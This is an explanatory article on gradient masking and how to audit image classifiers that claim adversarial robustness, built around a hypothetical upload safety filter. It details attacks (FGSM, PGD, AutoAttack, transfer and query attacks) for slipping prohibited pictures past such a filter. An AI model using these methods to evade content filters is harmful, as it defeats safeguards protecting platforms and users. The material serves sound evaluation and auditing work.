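# Gradient masking and the auditing of machine learning models claimed to be robust

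## How robustness is claimed and how attacks test it

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs. Developers usually measure it by attacking their own model and counting the answers that stay correct. This count can greatly overstate the model's robustness. One common cause is gradient masking, in which the model still has weaknesses but the information that the attack follows does not lead to them.

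The research is older than modern neural networks. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, trace it to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues fooled spam filters by changing the e-mails. About ten years later, Szegedy and colleagues found that barely noticeable changes to a picture could make an image-recognition network give the wrong answer. They coined the term "adversarial example", and a large literature of attacks and defences followed.

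### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the model gets it wrong. Suppose a website runs a safety filter that sorts every picture its users upload into ten categories, some permitted and some not. A user who wants to publish a prohibited picture adjusts its pixels until the filter puts it in a permitted category, although it looks the same to a person. The filter's developer reports that it keeps 62% accuracy under attack when the limit, ε, is 8/255.

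A robustness claim means nothing without a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, what the attacker may change, and by how much. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change to an input that the threat model allows. A digital picture stores a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, usually as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers divide by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker raise or lower every value by up to 8 on the original scale. If x is the original picture and x′ is the altered one, then |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every value i. The largest of these differences is the ℓ∞ distance between the two pictures. Other threat models limit the overall (Euclidean) size of the change, or the number of pixels that differ.

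A white-box attack uses full knowledge of the model and its defence, while a black-box attack uses only the model's outputs. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) advises developers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule that cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century. A defence may rely on a secret only if the defender can easily replace it and nobody can extract it by querying the system.

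Real uploaders can exceed the limit of 8 levels per value, and they can also crop, rotate or redraw the image. Carlini and colleagues concede that such distance limits match real threats poorly, but they defend them as a starting point because a model that fails under small, precisely defined changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after an attack. Suppose the filter's developer used 1,000 test pictures. The filter classified 900 of them correctly before the attack, and the attack found adversarial examples for 280 of those. The remaining 620 make up the reported 62%. The public leaderboard RobustBench lists 98 models at the same budget for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten categories. Their robust accuracy averages 53.44%, and the best model reaches 75.28%,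 according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). The filter's figure would be good but plausible.

### Following the gradient

Most strong attacks use the same mathematics as training. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on a picture x whose correct label is y. The common cross-entropy loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 at p = 0.9 and about 2.3 at p = 0.1. Training adjusts θ to lower the loss, while such an attack keeps θ fixed and adjusts x to raise it.

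To find which changes to the picture raise the loss, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL. The gradient is a list with one number for every value in the picture, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as that value rises. If the number for one red value is 0.4, raising that value by 0.01 raises the loss by roughly 0.004. A single backward pass through the network computes the whole list. However, the gradient describes the loss only very close to x, and the loss may behave quite differently a few levels away.

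The simplest attack takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which spends the entire budget at once:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every input value by exactly ε, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", which introduced the method, explains why this works by starting from a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If the picture has n values and the weights have average size m, a change that follows the sign of every weight shifts the total by ε·m·n. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so with m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255 the total shifts by almost 1, although each value contributes only about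 0.0003 on average. Random noise of the same size has no such effect, because its contributions cancel on average. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate of a simple classifier to 99.9%.

A single step trusts the gradient at x over the whole distance to x′. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead and recomputes the gradient after each:

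xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

In this formula, xᵗ is the picture after t steps, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which returns the picture to the permitted region whenever a step leaves it. The projection is easy to compute under the filter's threat model. If a value has drifted 10 levels from the original, the projection moves it back to 8 levels away. Attackers often run PGD from several random starting points within the budget.

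Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave reasons to trust this procedure. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different points, but the loss at those points was nearly always about the same. From this they conjectured that no attack that relies on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. They also acknowledged that there might be isolated points with a much higher loss that PGD does not find.

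### Attacks without the target's gradients

An attacker who cannot compute the target's gradients has two main options. The first is a transfer attack, in which the attacker trains or obtains a substitute model, computes adversarial examples on it, and tries them on the target. This often works because models with different designs and training data tend to make the same mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues compared an ordinary network with one that had also trained on adversarial examples. The adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6% of the examples computed on the ordinary network, and the ordinary network misclassified 40.9% of those computed on the adversarially trained one.

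Alternatively, the attacker can query the target itself. If the filter returns a confidence score for each category, the attacker can change the picture slightly, see how the scores change, and estimate the gradient from the differences. Square Attack instead tries random changes and keeps those that help, without estimating the gradient. If the filter returns only a category, the attacker can still use the Boundary Attack, which moves along the border between a wrong answer and the right one to find the point nearest to the original picture. Carlini and colleagues report that the Boundary Attack often rivals the best white-box attacks but needs many more queries.

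### AutoAttack

PGD leaves several choices to the person who runs it, and a poor choice makes the model look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss as two reasons PGD fails. They proposed AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that are run together without being tuned for each defence.

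| Component | What it looks for | Target's gradients | Standard effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy loss | the highest loss within the budget | yes | one run of 100 steps |
| APGD with DLR loss | a particular wrong category, within the budget | yes | 100 steps for each of 9 wrong categories |
| FAB | the smallest change that produces a particular wrong category | yes | 100 steps for each of 9 wrong categories |
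| Square Attack | a wrong answer, by random search on the scores | no | 5,000 queries |

APGD, or Auto-PGD, is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress at preset iterations. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss found has stopped improving, it halves the step size and restarts from the image with the highest loss so far.

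The second loss function deals with a weakness of cross-entropy. When a model is extremely confident, p is so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and PGD has nothing to follow. A developer can cause this merely by multiplying all the model's scores by a large constant, which changes none of its decisions. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) avoids the problem. For a picture that the model classifies correctly, with z₁, z₂ and z₃ as its three highest raw scores, the basic form is

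DLR = −(z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃)

Any constant multiplier cancels out of the fraction. AutoAttack uses a variant that steers towards one chosen wrong category at a time.

AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks makes the model misclassify it. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 non-randomised models from recent papers. For all but one, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported, and in 13 cases the difference exceeded 10 percentage points. They recommended it as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack. RobustBench still uses it, but researchers do not always run it in full, so figures labelled "AutoAttack" can come from different versions of the test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), for example, leaves out FAB and tests on a fixed quarter of the images, and its figures are about 0.5% above RobustBench's.

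### Two ways to claim robustness

The filter's developer could have reached 62% by changing how the model learns. Mądry and colleagues expressed the goal of adversarial training as two nested problems:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner problem, an attacker looks for the change δ, within the budget, that raises the loss most. The developer solves the outer problem by choosing parameters that keep this worst loss low on average (E) over the data. In practice the developer runs PGD on each batch of training pictures and updates the model on the results. If the true maximum loss for a picture is small, that picture has no adversarial example within the budget. But PGD only approximates the maximum, so the guarantee is only as good as the search. The search was fairly good for the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, since AutoAttack lowered its reported robust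 accuracy only from 47.04% to 44.04%.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. Bunzel found that the CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench score on average 7.59 percentage points lower on such pictures than standard models with the same or a related architecture. To avoid this loss, a defender can leave a trained classifier unchanged and clean its inputs instead. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, write such a defence as f(g(x)), where f is the existing classifier and g is a preprocessing step that returns nearly the same picture, for example after removing noise. The step g is meant to remove the attacker's changes before the picture reaches f. A white-box attacker knows both g and f, so a fair test has to attack the two together.

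### What a failed attack establishes

The true robust accuracy of the filter is the share of test pictures that it classifies correctly under every permitted alteration. Nobody can check every alteration, because each of the 3,072 values in a picture of 32 by 32 pixels can take up to 17 levels within the budget. That gives as many as 10³⁷⁸⁰ permitted pictures, and a run of PGD visits perhaps a hundred. One adversarial example is enough to show that the filter is not robust on a given picture. If PGD finds none, a better attack still might. The 620 pictures that survived may therefore include some that are not robust, so 62% is an upper bound on the true figure. Athalye and colleagues describe this as an asymmetry between an attacker, who has to show only one way past a defence, and a defender, who has to show that there is none.

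True robust accuracy can be slightly or far below the bound. Two of the CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested came with claims close to the filter's. Carmon and colleagues had reported 62.5%, and AutoAttack measured 59.53%, while Zhang and Wang had reported 60.6%, and AutoAttack measured only 36.64%. Nobody could have told from the reported figures which claim was sounder. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found an even larger drop. Attacks they designed for that defence reduced its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%, at the filter's budget of 8/255. A misclassified image counts against a claim only if the change to it stays within the budget, and they had to correct their first version because a bug had made the changes ten times larger than the defence allowed.

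A lower bound requires a different kind of evidence. Certified robustness is a proof, sometimes with a stated probability, that no change within the budget alters the prediction. The share of test pictures that the model classifies correctly and that have such a proof cannot exceed the true robust accuracy, which gives

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

For one MNIST model, Croce and Hein gave both a proven lower bound on robust accuracy, 93.32%, and an upper bound measured by attacks, 93.96%. The model's robustness is therefore unknown on only 0.64% of the test images. The filter has no certificate, so its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from zero to 62%.

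People who did not build the filter also have to judge that range. An external audit is an assessment of a model or its safeguards by a party other than the developer. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An auditor who reruns the developer's attack will get 62% again, and the reviewer of a safety case may take the agreement for confirmation. But Carlini and colleagues warn that attacks very often fail only because of a correctable error in how they were applied, and a rerun repeats the error. The auditor and the reviewer need to know whether the attack failed on the 620 surviving pictures because no adversarial example exists or because something misled the search.

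## What gradient masking is and what it is not

Gradient masking is one possible reason the attack failed on the filter's 620 surviving pictures. A model masks its gradients at a picture when adversarial examples exist within the budget but the gradients do not usefully point towards them. If no adversarial example exists within the budget, the model is robust at that picture, whatever its gradients look like. Carlini and colleagues note that masking can make an attack fail without shrinking the set of changes that would fool the model.

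### Three definitions

The term comes from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), which uses it for defences that produce a model without useful gradients. Its example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each picture the label of the most similar training picture. Slightly changing a picture usually doesn't change which training picture is most similar, so the output stays constant and an attacker has no gradient to follow. The classifier still mislabels some slightly changed pictures, and an attacker can find them by building a smoothed version of the classifier, attacking that, and trying the resulting pictures on the original.

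Papernot and colleagues also measured how much attacks that use a model's own gradients can underestimate its vulnerability. They trained one network on adversarial examples with ε = 0.15 and attacked it with ε = 0.3. Examples computed from the network's own gradients fooled it 10.12% of the time, while examples computed on a substitute model fooled it 38.54% of the time. When they trained with ε = 0.3 instead, the two rates were almost equal, at 0.91% and 1.31%.

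Zhang and colleagues define the vague word "useful" more precisely. They say a defence masks its gradients if the gradient at a picture is a poor guide to where the closest adversarial examples lie. This includes a gradient that is large, smooth and correctly computed but points the wrong way. However, nobody can apply the definition directly, because that requires knowing where the closest adversarial examples are, which is what a tester uses the gradient to find.

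Athalye and colleagues use a narrower term, obfuscated gradients, for masking that follows necessarily from how a defence is built. They contrast it with masking that a model learns during training. They distinguish three types:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the defence contains a step that has no usable derivative or because the computation is numerically unstable.
- Stochastic gradients come from a defence that makes random choices each time it classifies a picture. A gradient computed for one set of choices may be wrong for the next.
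- Vanishing and exploding gradients come from very long computations, for example when a defence runs a network repeatedly on its own output. A backward pass multiplies the rates of change of all the steps. If each of 100 steps halves the gradient, the result shrinks by a factor of about 10³⁰, and if each doubles it, the result grows by as much.

A staircase function is a simple example of shattering. In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) proposed rounding every input value up to the next multiple of 1/255. Ordinary digital pictures already consist of such multiples, so if the filter's developer added this step, the filter would classify them exactly as before, and all its adversarial examples in that format would still work. But the gradient would be zero at almost every point, because the staircase is flat except at its jumps.

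The staircase also invalidates measurements that are not attacks. CLEVER is a score that samples gradients around an input to estimate how large a change is needed to fool the model. Goodfellow showed that the sampled gradients would all be zero here, so CLEVER would rate the model as highly robust, without any warning that the method did not apply. An auditor who replaced PGD with another gradient-based measurement could therefore repeat the developer's mistake.

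### The scaled-weights example

A classifier with two inputs and two classes shows how masking can arise from arithmetic alone. It computes a margin, m = 10x₁ + 10x₂, and assigns class A if m is positive and class B if m is negative. The input (0.1, 0.1) belongs to class A and has a margin of 2. Lowering both values by d lowers the margin by 20d, so the predicted class changes once d exceeds 0.1. Since no smaller change is enough, the input lies 0.1 from the boundary in the maximum norm (ℓ∞). A budget of 0.11 therefore allows adversarial examples, such as (−0.01, −0.01).

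The cross-entropy loss for this input is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Its gradient for each input value is

−10 / (1 + eᵐ) ≈ −1.2

The minus sign means that the loss rises as the values fall. PGD lowers both values and soon crosses the boundary.

Multiplying both weights by 100 raises the margin to 200, but the boundary is still the line x₁ + x₂ = 0. The classifier gives every input the same answer as before, and the distance is still 0.1. The loss, however, is now almost perfectly flat. Its slope with respect to the margin is about 10⁻⁸⁷, and multiplying by the weight of 1,000 gives an input gradient of about 10⁻⁸⁴. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and PGD never moves if it starts from the input itself.

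The attacker can fix this by minimizing the raw margin instead. The gradient of m is 1,000 for each input value, far too large to round to zero, so PGD succeeds again. Croce and Hein point out that a margin loss still depends on the scale of the scores, so an extreme multiplier could in principle defeat it. The DLR loss in AutoAttack does not have this weakness.

The same thing happens in real networks. Croce and Hein examined a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues and found that its cross-entropy gradients were almost entirely zero. At ε = 0.031, APGD with the cross-entropy loss left the model with 79.67% accuracy, close to its 81.30% on unaltered images. APGD with the DLR loss reduced it to 41.16%. Dividing all the model's scores by a constant also made ordinary PGD much more effective. Atzmon and colleagues had reported only 43.17% accuracy under attack, so their published claim did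 not depend on the test affected by masking.

### Robust models with a flat loss

A small gradient is not in itself a sign of masking. In another classifier, with m = x₁ + x₂ + 1.8, the input (0.1, 0.1) again has a margin of 2, but both values must fall by 1 before the answer changes. The gradient is ten times smaller than in the original classifier because the boundary is ten times farther away.

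| Classifier | Margin | Distance to boundary | Size of gradient per value | PGD with a budget of 0.11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: m = 10x₁ + 10x₂ | 2 | 0.1 | 1.2 | finds an adversarial example |
| Scaled: m = 1000x₁ + 1000x₂ | 200 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁸⁴, rounded to 0 | does not move, although adversarial examples exist |
| Robust: m = x₁ + x₂ + 1.8 | 2 | 1 | 0.12 | moves to the edge of the budget, where the answer is still right |

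The scaled and the robust classifier would have the same accuracy under PGD, since the attack fails on both. But only on the robust classifier did PGD move the input in the best possible direction and use its full perturbation budget without changing the prediction.

A trained network that masks its gradients can have larger gradients than an undefended one, contrary to what the scaled classifier might lead an auditor to expect. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) measured the average gradient size in 25 CIFAR-10 networks. It was 0.02 in a network trained on PGD examples, 0.21 in an ordinary, undefended network, and 0.74 in a network that had trained on large FGSM perturbations and was masking its gradients. When Gomes followed the gradient away from a picture, the loss of robust networks rose slowly. The loss of masked networks rose sharply close to the picture and then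 fell steeply, so a single large step overshot the region of high loss.

### Attacks with too few steps

An attack can also fail on a model with good gradients. Suppose PGD attacks the original classifier with a step size of 0.01 and stops after five steps. Both inputs have then fallen from 0.1 to 0.05, the margin is 1, and the answer is still correct. Each step went in the right direction, and eleven steps would have changed the answer. The attack failed because it stopped too early, whereas on the scaled classifier a million steps from the same starting point would make no progress.

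Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps and checking that the attack does not succeed more often. If it does, the original attack had not converged. Otherwise, the model may be robust or it may be masking its gradients, and this check cannot distinguish between them. An attack can also run for too few steps on a model that masks its gradients, because progress is slow when the gradients are only approximately correct. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps, depending on how many each attack needed to converge.

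### Imbalanced gradients

A multi-class network's margin loss is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class. An attack can increase this loss by raising the wrong score or lowering the correct one, and the gradient adds the two effects. In *Imbalanced Gradients*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) found models in which one effect outweighs the other and points the attack in the wrong direction.

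They illustrate this with a single input value, x = 0, which the attacker may change by up to 2. Increasing x lowers the correct class's score quickly, while decreasing x raises the wrong class's score more slowly. The combined gradient therefore leads the attack to x = 2, where the model's answer is still correct. The adversarial example is at x = −2, and the attack would have found it by following the wrong class's score alone.

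These gradients exist, contain no randomness, and need not be tiny or huge, so they do not fit any of the three types of obfuscated gradients. Ma and colleagues say that the tests for obfuscated gradients do not detect them, but still classify the effect as a form of gradient masking. It also meets the definition that Zhang and colleagues give. An auditor who checks only for rounding, randomness and very deep computations would miss it.

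Ma and colleagues designed an attack that optimises one of the two scores for its first 20 steps and the full margin for the remaining 80. For six of the 17 defences they tested, robust accuracy was more than 2 percentage points lower under this attack than under the best existing single attack that did not aim at a particular wrong class. For a defence called Adversarial Interpolation, robust accuracy was 73.05% under PGD and 45.07% under the new attack. However, a full run of AutoAttack already exposes most of this effect, since an ensemble that included the new attack improved on it by at most 0.4 points.

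One cause of gradient masking is label smoothing, a training technique that gives the wrong classes a small share of the target probability instead of none. Ma and colleagues trained an ordinary network with and without it. Label smoothing raised accuracy under the PGD attack from 0% to 10.86%, but accuracy under their own attack was 0% in both cases.

### Why the developer's intention does not matter

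These definitions do not depend on the developer's intent. Goodfellow says that a defender may use gradient masking "intentionally or unintentionally, knowingly or unknowingly". A developer can add label smoothing for reasons unrelated to attacks, and large scores can arise in training without anyone choosing them.

Developers can miss gradient masking even when they test carefully. Buckman and colleagues proposed thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, to make networks behave less linearly. They realised that standard PGD could not handle the encoding, so they built a special attack for it. Under that attack, a CIFAR-10 model kept 50% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues concluded that the encoding shatters gradients. They used BPDA, which substitutes a smooth function when computing gradients, and reduced the accuracy to 0% under the same budget.

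A model can also learn to mask its gradients without any design feature that a reviewer could identify as the cause. Gomes compares this to reward hacking, in which a system gets a good score in a way its designers did not want. Adversarial training rewards a low loss under the training attack, and the model can achieve this by making the attack ineffective.

An outside attacker faces the same model whether its developer was dishonest, careless or unlucky, so an auditor can report masking without accusing anyone of deception. A developer's sincere assurance that the defence was not designed to hide gradients is not evidence that the defence doesn't hide them.

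### Masking as a matter of degree

A gradient can be slightly or badly misleading. Gomes tried to measure the extent of masking with five quantities:

- the average size of the gradient;
- the similarity between the direction that FGSM takes and the direction in which PGD ends up;
- the similarity between successive PGD perturbations;
- the error made by treating the network as linear around the picture;
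- the similarity between the gradient at the picture and the gradient at the nearest point on the boundary, as estimated by an attack called DeepFool.

The two measures based on PGD worked best. They separated the networks that other tests had marked as masked, and they tracked how far accuracy fell when a stronger attack replaced FGSM. The comparison with the nearest boundary point worked worst, although it is closest to Zhang and colleagues' definition. Gomes suggests that DeepFool may not find the nearest point equally well in every network. The comparison may also be unfair to robust networks, whose boundaries are farther away.

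The table gives accuracy at ε = 8/255 for five of the networks. A similarity of 1 means FGSM and PGD went in the same direction, and 0 means their directions were unrelated.

| Network | No attack | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack | FGSM–PGD similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.0% | 28.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.07 |
| Training on PGD examples, ε = 8/255 | 66.0% | 35.0% | 29.5% | 27.5% | 0.72 |
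| Training on FGSM examples, ε = 16/255 | 71.0% | 77.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.07 |
| Gradient clipping (limits each training update) | 93.0% | 54.0% | 11.5% | 0.0% | 0.12 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 91.5% | 76.0% | 73.5% | 39.0% | 0.45 |

These figures support the idea that gradient masking comes in degrees, but not that the degrees fall on a single scale. The network trained on FGSM examples has one of the lowest similarities, yet PGD breaks it completely. Adversarial Interpolation does much better on the similarity measure, but PGD misses far more of its weakness, giving a result 34.5 points above AutoAttack's. How severe the masking is depends on which attack the tester uses.

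The similarity measure has two further weaknesses. The ordinary network, which nobody would call robust, scores as low as the worst masked one because PGD corrects its direction after the first step. A low score therefore suggests masking only when the model also appears to resist attack. The measure also assumes that PGD's final direction is correct. PGD missed many adversarial examples on Adversarial Interpolation, so the score of 0.45 there partly reflects agreement between two failed attacks. Gomes acknowledges that the values vary with the network's architecture and that the measures are based more on intuition and experiment than on theory. The paper is a preprint that still contains drafting notes, and its numbers are better used as illustrations than as audit thresholds.

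### Partly robust models

Masking can vary between inputs, so a model can be robust on some and masked on others. In Croce and Hein's evaluation, for example, a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues kept nearly 80% accuracy under an attack using the cross-entropy loss, and about 40% under all of AutoAttack. By contrast, a model by Pang and colleagues kept 89.48% accuracy under APGD with the cross-entropy loss but 0.00% with the DLR loss.

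Finding masking in the filter would therefore not show that its true robust accuracy is zero. If a better attack breaks 200 of the 620 surviving pictures, the bound falls from 62% to 42%, and the auditor still does not know whether the remaining 420 would survive an even better attack.

### Gradients that look meaningful

Zhang and colleagues warn against concluding that a defence is robust because its gradients make sense to people. Gradients make sense in this way if cat-like features appear when an attacker starts from a blank image and keeps changing it to raise the score for "cat". Robust models often have this property, and it seems to show both that the gradients work and that the model relies on the same features as a person. But the gradients of Ensemble Everything Everywhere were also highly meaningful in this sense, and Zhang and colleagues cut that defence's accuracy from 62%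 to 11%. An earlier defence, ME-Net, also produced interpretable gradients but had only modest robustness.

The blank-image demonstration allows changes of any size, while the threat model allows only 8 levels per value. Following the gradient over a long distance can produce a recognisable cat even when the loss has many small bumps around the original picture, where the attack has to work. Developers can also train a network specifically to have gradients that resemble natural images. Chan and colleagues did this and reported 15.5% robust accuracy, but Croce and Hein measured 0.26%. Ordinary APGD with the cross-entropy loss had already reduced it to 2.06%, so the gradients were useful to an attacker and the model was not robust.

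### Is a defence secure if no known attack can optimise against it?

A developer might accept all this and still defend masking by arguing that real attackers have limited time and skill. If no known attack can make progress against the filter, attackers may never find the adversarial examples that exist. Cryptography is similar, since the correct key to an encrypted message always exists and security depends on the difficulty of finding it.

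The comparison with encryption fails on both the size of the difficulty and the evidence for it. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a computer testing a billion per second would need about 10²² years to try them all. Each extra bit doubles the work. Masking has no equivalent of key length that a defender can increase to make attacks reliably harder. If an attack on the filter takes a few days of computing, a motivated uploader can run it. Athalye and colleagues argue that making each adversarial example take ten seconds to find instead of one does not make a defence more robust, and that threat models should not place artificial limits on an attacker's computing power.

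Developers have also misjudged how hard their defenses are to attack. Xie and colleagues defended a classifier by randomly resizing and padding each picture. The strongest attack they tried left it with 32.8% accuracy, and they dismissed an attack that accounted for more of the random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack with EOT, which averages gradients over many random draws. Accuracy fell to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack on a picture as successful only if the classifier got it wrong ten times out of ten.

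An attacker may not need to optimise against the defended model. Papernot and colleagues attacked digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google using only the predicted labels. They trained a substitute model with 800 queries, and the adversarial examples they transferred from it fooled the Amazon model 96.19% of the time and the Google model 88.94% of the time, with ε = 0.3. Neither model had a special defence, so the result is little evidence of how well a defended model would resist, but it does show that an attack can succeed without access to the target's gradients.

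A narrower version of the developer's claim can still be reasonable. If the website limits how many pictures each user can submit and keeps the model secret, the developer may be able to show that an attack would need more queries than the limit allows. That claim is about how hard it is to attack a particular service, and it needs evidence about queries, accounts and substitute models. It does not show that the filter keeps 62% accuracy against every change of up to 8/255.

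## How training can produce masked gradients

Several training methods can mask a model's gradients. Researchers proposed most of them as defences, but one is meant to protect privacy.

### Single-step adversarial training

Adversarial training with PGD is slow because every step of the attack needs another pass through the network for every training picture. Early attempts to use adversarial training on large datasets therefore replaced PGD with a single gradient step. Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3, an image classifier, this way on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Their attack moved each picture one step towards the class to which the model gave the lowest probability, with a budget of up to 16/256.

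*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that adversarial training with a single-step attack has two very different solutions. The developer wants the one in which no permitted change to a picture produces a high loss. But the training loss is just as low in the other solution, which Tramèr and colleagues call a degenerate minimum. There, the loss surface bends so sharply near each picture that the attack's single step lands somewhere harmless, while other permitted changes still fool the model. This can happen because the attack computes its step from the same parameters that training adjusts, so training can weaken the attack as well as strengthen the model.

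Suppose a picture has only one value, 0, which an attacker may change by up to 8 levels, and the model is wrong at −5 and below. The loss rises to the left, so FGSM jumps to −8 and succeeds. Training can respond by moving the boundary beyond −8, which means learning a better way to separate the classes. It can also create a wrinkle half a level wide in the loss around 0, so that the loss at exactly 0 rises to the right. FGSM then jumps to +8, where the model is correct. The training loss falls, but the model still misclassifies everything from −5 to −8. An attacker who starts at 1.3 is outside the wrinkle, and PGD with steps of 2 levels reaches −6.7 after four steps.

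Tramèr and colleagues found this pattern in the Inception model. On 1,000 test pictures, the loss after the single step was 19% of the loss after an iterative attack for an ordinary Inception v3, and 7% for the adversarially trained one. The similarity between the directions of the two attacks fell from 0.13 in the ordinary model to 0.02 in the adversarially trained one. The average gradient was larger in the adversarially trained model (0.17 against 0.10), so a flat loss does not explain the result.

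The adversarially trained model had an error rate of 22.0% on unaltered pictures and 26.6% under the single-step attack, compared with 69.6% for the ordinary model under the same attack. Kurakin and colleagues had expected this robustness to extend to transfer attacks, but adversarial examples computed on another network, Inception v4, raised the adversarially trained model's error rate to 36.3%. When Tramèr and colleagues took a small random step before the gradient step, keeping the total change within the same limit, the error rate rose to 64.8%. Two gradient steps raised it to only 58.3%, so a random first step was better for finding adversarial examples than a step along the gradient at the original picture.

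Examples computed on the adversarially trained network fooled Inception v4 31.1% of the time, compared with 39.2% for those computed on the ordinary Inception v3. The adversarially trained network had become a worse source of adversarial examples in general. Memorising what single-step examples look like could explain the network's own low error rate, but it would not make the examples computed on it weaker against other models.

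Adding the random step to the training attack did not solve the problem. A digit classifier that Tramèr and colleagues trained this way kept over 90% accuracy under the randomised single-step attack but only 18.0% under PGD with 20 steps. Their remedy, ensemble adversarial training, takes some of the training examples from other networks, which stay fixed so that training cannot change their gradients. It lowered the highest error rate under transfer attacks from 40.8% to 33.4% for the best version of Inception v3, but white-box attacks remained about as effective.

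### Catastrophic overfitting

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) revived single-step training because it takes little compute. They started each FGSM step from a random point within the budget and trained a CIFAR-10 model to 45% accuracy under PGD, at ε = 8/255, in six minutes. They also found that such training can fail suddenly, which they called catastrophic overfitting. Within a couple of epochs (passes through the training data), accuracy under PGD drops to zero while the model becomes very good at resisting FGSM.

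Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded a collapse around epoch 23 of a plain FGSM training run. Gomes tested two models trained with plain FGSM at the same budget, one of which had collapsed.

| CIFAR-10 model trained with FGSM, ε = 8/255 | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Andriushchenko and Flammarion, before the collapse | 43.5% | 40.1% |
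| The same run, after the collapse | 86.7% | 0.0% |
| Gomes, model that did not collapse | 33.5% | 27.5% |
| Gomes, model that collapsed | 73.0% | 0.0% |

A developer who tested only with FGSM would see accuracy double just as the robustness disappeared.

FGSM finds the best possible change if the gradient is the same everywhere within the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore measured gradient alignment, the average cosine similarity between the gradient at a picture and the gradient at a random point nearby:

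E[ cos(∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y)) ]

Here η is a random change within the budget. The alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch, so the gradient at the picture became almost unrelated to the gradients around it.

They traced the cause in a tiny network with four filters, the small patterns of weights that the network slides across a picture. After the collapse, one filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies noise, so even a small random change altered the network's response. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks they found no particular filters responsible, so the explanation of how large models collapse is less complete.

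Researchers disagreed about why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues thought it made the training examples more varied, since FGSM from the original picture changes nearly every value by exactly ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing PGD training to use only such full-sized changes. The model reached 50.64% accuracy, compared with 50.48% under ordinary PGD training, so variety was not essential. They argued that a random start helps by making the average change smaller, because the gradient predicts the effect of small changes better. When they stopped training before any collapse, plain FGSM with a shorter step of 7/255 reached 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% of the random-start version.

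If that is right, a random start only postpones the problem. In their experiments it worked for budgets up to 9/255, but accuracy was 0% at 10/255. Longer training is also a risk, since *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that the random start delayed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70. The upload filter's budget of 8/255 would leave little margin below the limit.

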